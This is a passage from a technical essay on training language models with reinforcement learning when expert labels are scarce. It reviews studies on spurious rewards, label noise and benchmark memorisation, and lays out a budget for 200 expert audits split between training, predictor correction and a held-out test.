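Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report a stranger result in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The table shows the gains on the same test, MATH-500.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers labelled as incorrect | 24.1 |
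| Random | 21.4 |
| Answer in the right format | 13.8 |

The random reward contained no information about which answers were right, yet it produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often reasoned by writing computer code that it never ran. Spurious rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%, and the model tends to be more accurate when it reasons this way. The same rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2, models from other developers.

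Random advantages should cancel out on average, so something else must favour the useful habit. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which stops an update from changing a probability by more than a set percentage of its current value. With a 20% limit, a word with a probability of 0.80 can rise to 0.96, while one at 0.10 can rise only to 0.12. Clipping may therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do.

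Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small for a model to learn from, although clipping does make the model's output less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They attribute these gains to accurate models producing few wrong answers, which leaves fewer errors for a random reward to reinforce. They cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from random rewards and attribute the reported gains to quirks of the algorithm and evaluation.

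Another reply is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On a new benchmark that Qwen couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

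Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, saw gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared saved versions of OLMo 2 from different points in its original training. Two versions each initially solved 3.5% of the problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one version and 55% for the other, so their equal starting scores didn't reflect how much training could bring out.

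In another test, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of a model on identical attempts with identical random rewards. The earlier version came from the end of general training on web text, and the later one from just after training on selected, task-focused text had begun. When the later version had written the attempts, its accuracy rose by 13.7 points on average, compared with 2.9 for the earlier version. Since the data and rewards were the same, the difference in gains must come from the model. Single runs varied widely. When the earlier version had written the attempts, the later version's best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, but its average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points.

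Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, but all sides accept that a score can rise a long way without the reward teaching the model the skill. A developer who trains a model on 200 audits and sees it improve should therefore repeat the training with the audit results shuffled. If the model improves nearly as much, the auditors' judgements contributed little.

### Wrong labels that matter

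Some researchers took these results to mean that models can learn from very poor labels. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) checked the supposedly incorrect answers that Shao and colleagues had used. At least 16% were correct but had been marked incorrect because the problem had several valid answers or the checking program had not recognised a different format.

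After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems whose labels were all wrong. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained with correct labels, and no better than when rewarded for format alone. Five newer algorithms did no better than the basic one when half the labels were wrong. Training with random numbers as answers made the model worse than it was before training, which the impossible answer in Wang and colleagues' experiment did not do. The effect of unreachable labels evidently depends on the model and the setup.

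Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors. They checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected mistakes in 372 of them (62%). Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

These findings seem to conflict with experiments in which training worked despite very noisy rewards. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. By the formula above, flipping 40% of verdicts multiplies the number of examples needed by 25. A run with an automatic checker can often supply that many, but a run with 40-hour audits cannot. Even with automatic checking, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped.

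The kind of error matters too. Zhu and Kang used the model's own mistakes as wrong labels. The model could easily repeat these mistakes, and its average reward was 149% higher on the wrong labels than on correct ones. Experts who share a model's misconceptions would produce similar labels.

If errors are random and the developer knows how common they are, a correction to the algorithm can help. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, developed two corrections for group-relative training. The more stable one needs only the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers, which they estimate by sending some rejected answers to a second checker. *Checking the Checkers* reports that this correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test where the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats. The correction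 failed on Zhu and Kang's labels even with the true error rates.

### Which examples are worth labelling

A developer can also get more training signal from each audit by choosing what to audit. Groups with mixed results give the strongest signal, so the best tasks are those the policy sometimes gets right. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) compares ways of choosing examples for group-relative training under a labelling budget. Hard examples worked best for reasoning tasks, while difficulty made no difference for knowledge tasks. But an example can be too hard to help much. In Wang and colleagues' study, training on a problem that the model almost never solved raised MATH500 accuracy by only 9 points, while most other problems raised it by about 30.

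Selecting good examples can require labeling the whole pool first, which is the work selection is meant to save. Wang and colleagues chose their problems by first training on all 1,209 for 500 steps and ranking them by how much the model's accuracy on each varied. The ranking helped only moderately. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the 16 top-ranked problems gave an average score of 42.5 across the six tests, compared with 40.2 for 16 random ones.

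The choice of which examples to label seems to matter more when the labels have to correct a reward that is going wrong. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which a model learned mostly from its own answers, which usually ends in collapse. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. This fits Lin and colleagues' reason for auditing top-rated proposals.

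Time that experts spend labelling is also time they can't spend on other work. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) studies how to divide a budget between example answers for the model to imitate and data for reinforcement learning. *Hidden Cartographer* (2026) sets separate budgets for labelling and training. It selects examples in stages for experts to label, then trains on only some of them. In research, a label can cost thousands of times more than a training step, so there is little reason to discard an audit unless it turns out to be wrong.

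### Bringing out a skill or teaching it

The mathematics experiments mostly brought out skills that the models already had. The clearest evidence is a test with no training. When Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a model-written solution in the prompt of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its MATH500 accuracy rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, nearly as high as the 79.2% it reached after training on the problem.

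A modest number of audits might be enough to teach a language model some research habits. For example, a model can already explain why two classifiers being compared need equal training time, so it may only have to learn to apply that rule consistently. Learning to judge which of several flaws makes a study worthless may take more audits. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviewer found many of the same faults as the experts but couldn't tell which ones mattered.

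Models have usually needed thousands of labels to learn a judgement. Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and Tong and colleagues' citation judges kept improving as their training data grew towards 720,341 pairs. A few hundred labels can be enough for a narrower judgement. Sharma and colleagues, for example, used 572 labelled questions for judging whether a reviewer's question is specific. But when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on 300 records of past experiments, it got worse.

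Reward can reinforce only good work that the model produces. If the model makes a sound judgement in 1% of its attempts, auditing 200 random attempts will yield about two examples to reinforce.

An inexpensive test before training can suggest which case applies. The developer gives the policy clear instructions and a few good examples, and experts audit a small sample of the results. If the work improves greatly, the policy already has the skill. If it doesn't, the skill may still be latent, as in Mao and colleagues' two versions with equal scores, but the developer has less reason to expect a few audits to bring it out.

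### A budget for 200 audits

Suppose a developer can afford 200 audits of 40 hours each, or 8,000 hours. As direct rewards, they would last for about three training steps of the size that Yang and colleagues used, with 64 attempts per step. A predictor therefore has to supply most of the reward, and the developer might divide the audits like this:

| Purpose | Audits | Hours | What the experts audit |
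|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80 | 3,200 | The policy's highest-rated proposals, in four rounds of 20 |
| Correcting the predictor | 40 | 1,600 | Random proposals from the current policy, in four rounds of 10 |
| Held-out test | 80 | 3,200 | One attempt by the untrained policy and one by the trained policy at each of 40 new tasks |

The 80 training audits go into the predictor's records, where each can affect the scores of thousands of later proposals. As in LM2LM, they should expose most large overestimates.

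The 40 random audits measure the predictor's errors on ordinary proposals, but they are too few to correct each reward separately. If the policy makes 25,000 proposals, p is 0.0016 and the multiplier for the added variance is 624. Even with a typical prediction error of 0.1, correcting each reward would add about 100 times the variance of the true scores. The developer should instead use these audits to adjust the predictor as a whole.

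If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, one round of ten audits measures their average to within about 0.06, and all four rounds to within about 0.03. Ranking the proposals correctly matters more for training, and ten audits are a weak test of that. If the predictions had become useless, their correlation with the audited outcomes in a sample of ten could easily fall anywhere between −0.6 and +0.6. With all 40 audits, the range narrows to about ±0.3. The rounds can therefore detect a collapse in the predictor's accuracy, but not a gradual decline.

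After each round, the developer can add the random audits to the predictor's records, since the next round will provide new ones for measuring it. If the developer instead uses the same audits to train and correct the predictor, its errors on them will look too small. Setting some aside avoids this but wastes data. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that it is better to use all the labels for both purposes, with each prediction coming from a model trained on the other labels.

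The held-out audits must stay out of the predictor's records and out of any choice between versions of the policy. Auditors should not know which policy produced which attempt. With 40 attempts per policy, the smallest improvement that the test has an 80% chance of detecting is:

| Type of result | Smallest detectable improvement |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, near a 50% success rate | 31 percentage points |
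| Score from 0 to 1, standard deviation 0.25 | 0.16 |
| The same score, with predictions for 1,000 more attempts by each policy | 0.10 |

The last row uses prediction-powered inference and assumes a typical prediction error of 0.1 on the untrained policy's work and 0.2 on the trained policy's. Comparing results task by task would improve all three figures somewhat. Even so, the test could easily miss a gain like the one in Goel and colleagues' study, where experts' average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, a gain of 0.06 on this scale.

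The best way to divide audits between training and the held-out test depends on the results of the small test before training. If good instructions alone bring out most of the skill, the developer can move perhaps 40 audits from training to the held-out test, which would then cover 60 tasks. If the policy still succeeds only 5% of the time, 80 audits of typical attempts would include about four successes, so the developer should start with easier tasks or a better model before using the experts' time.
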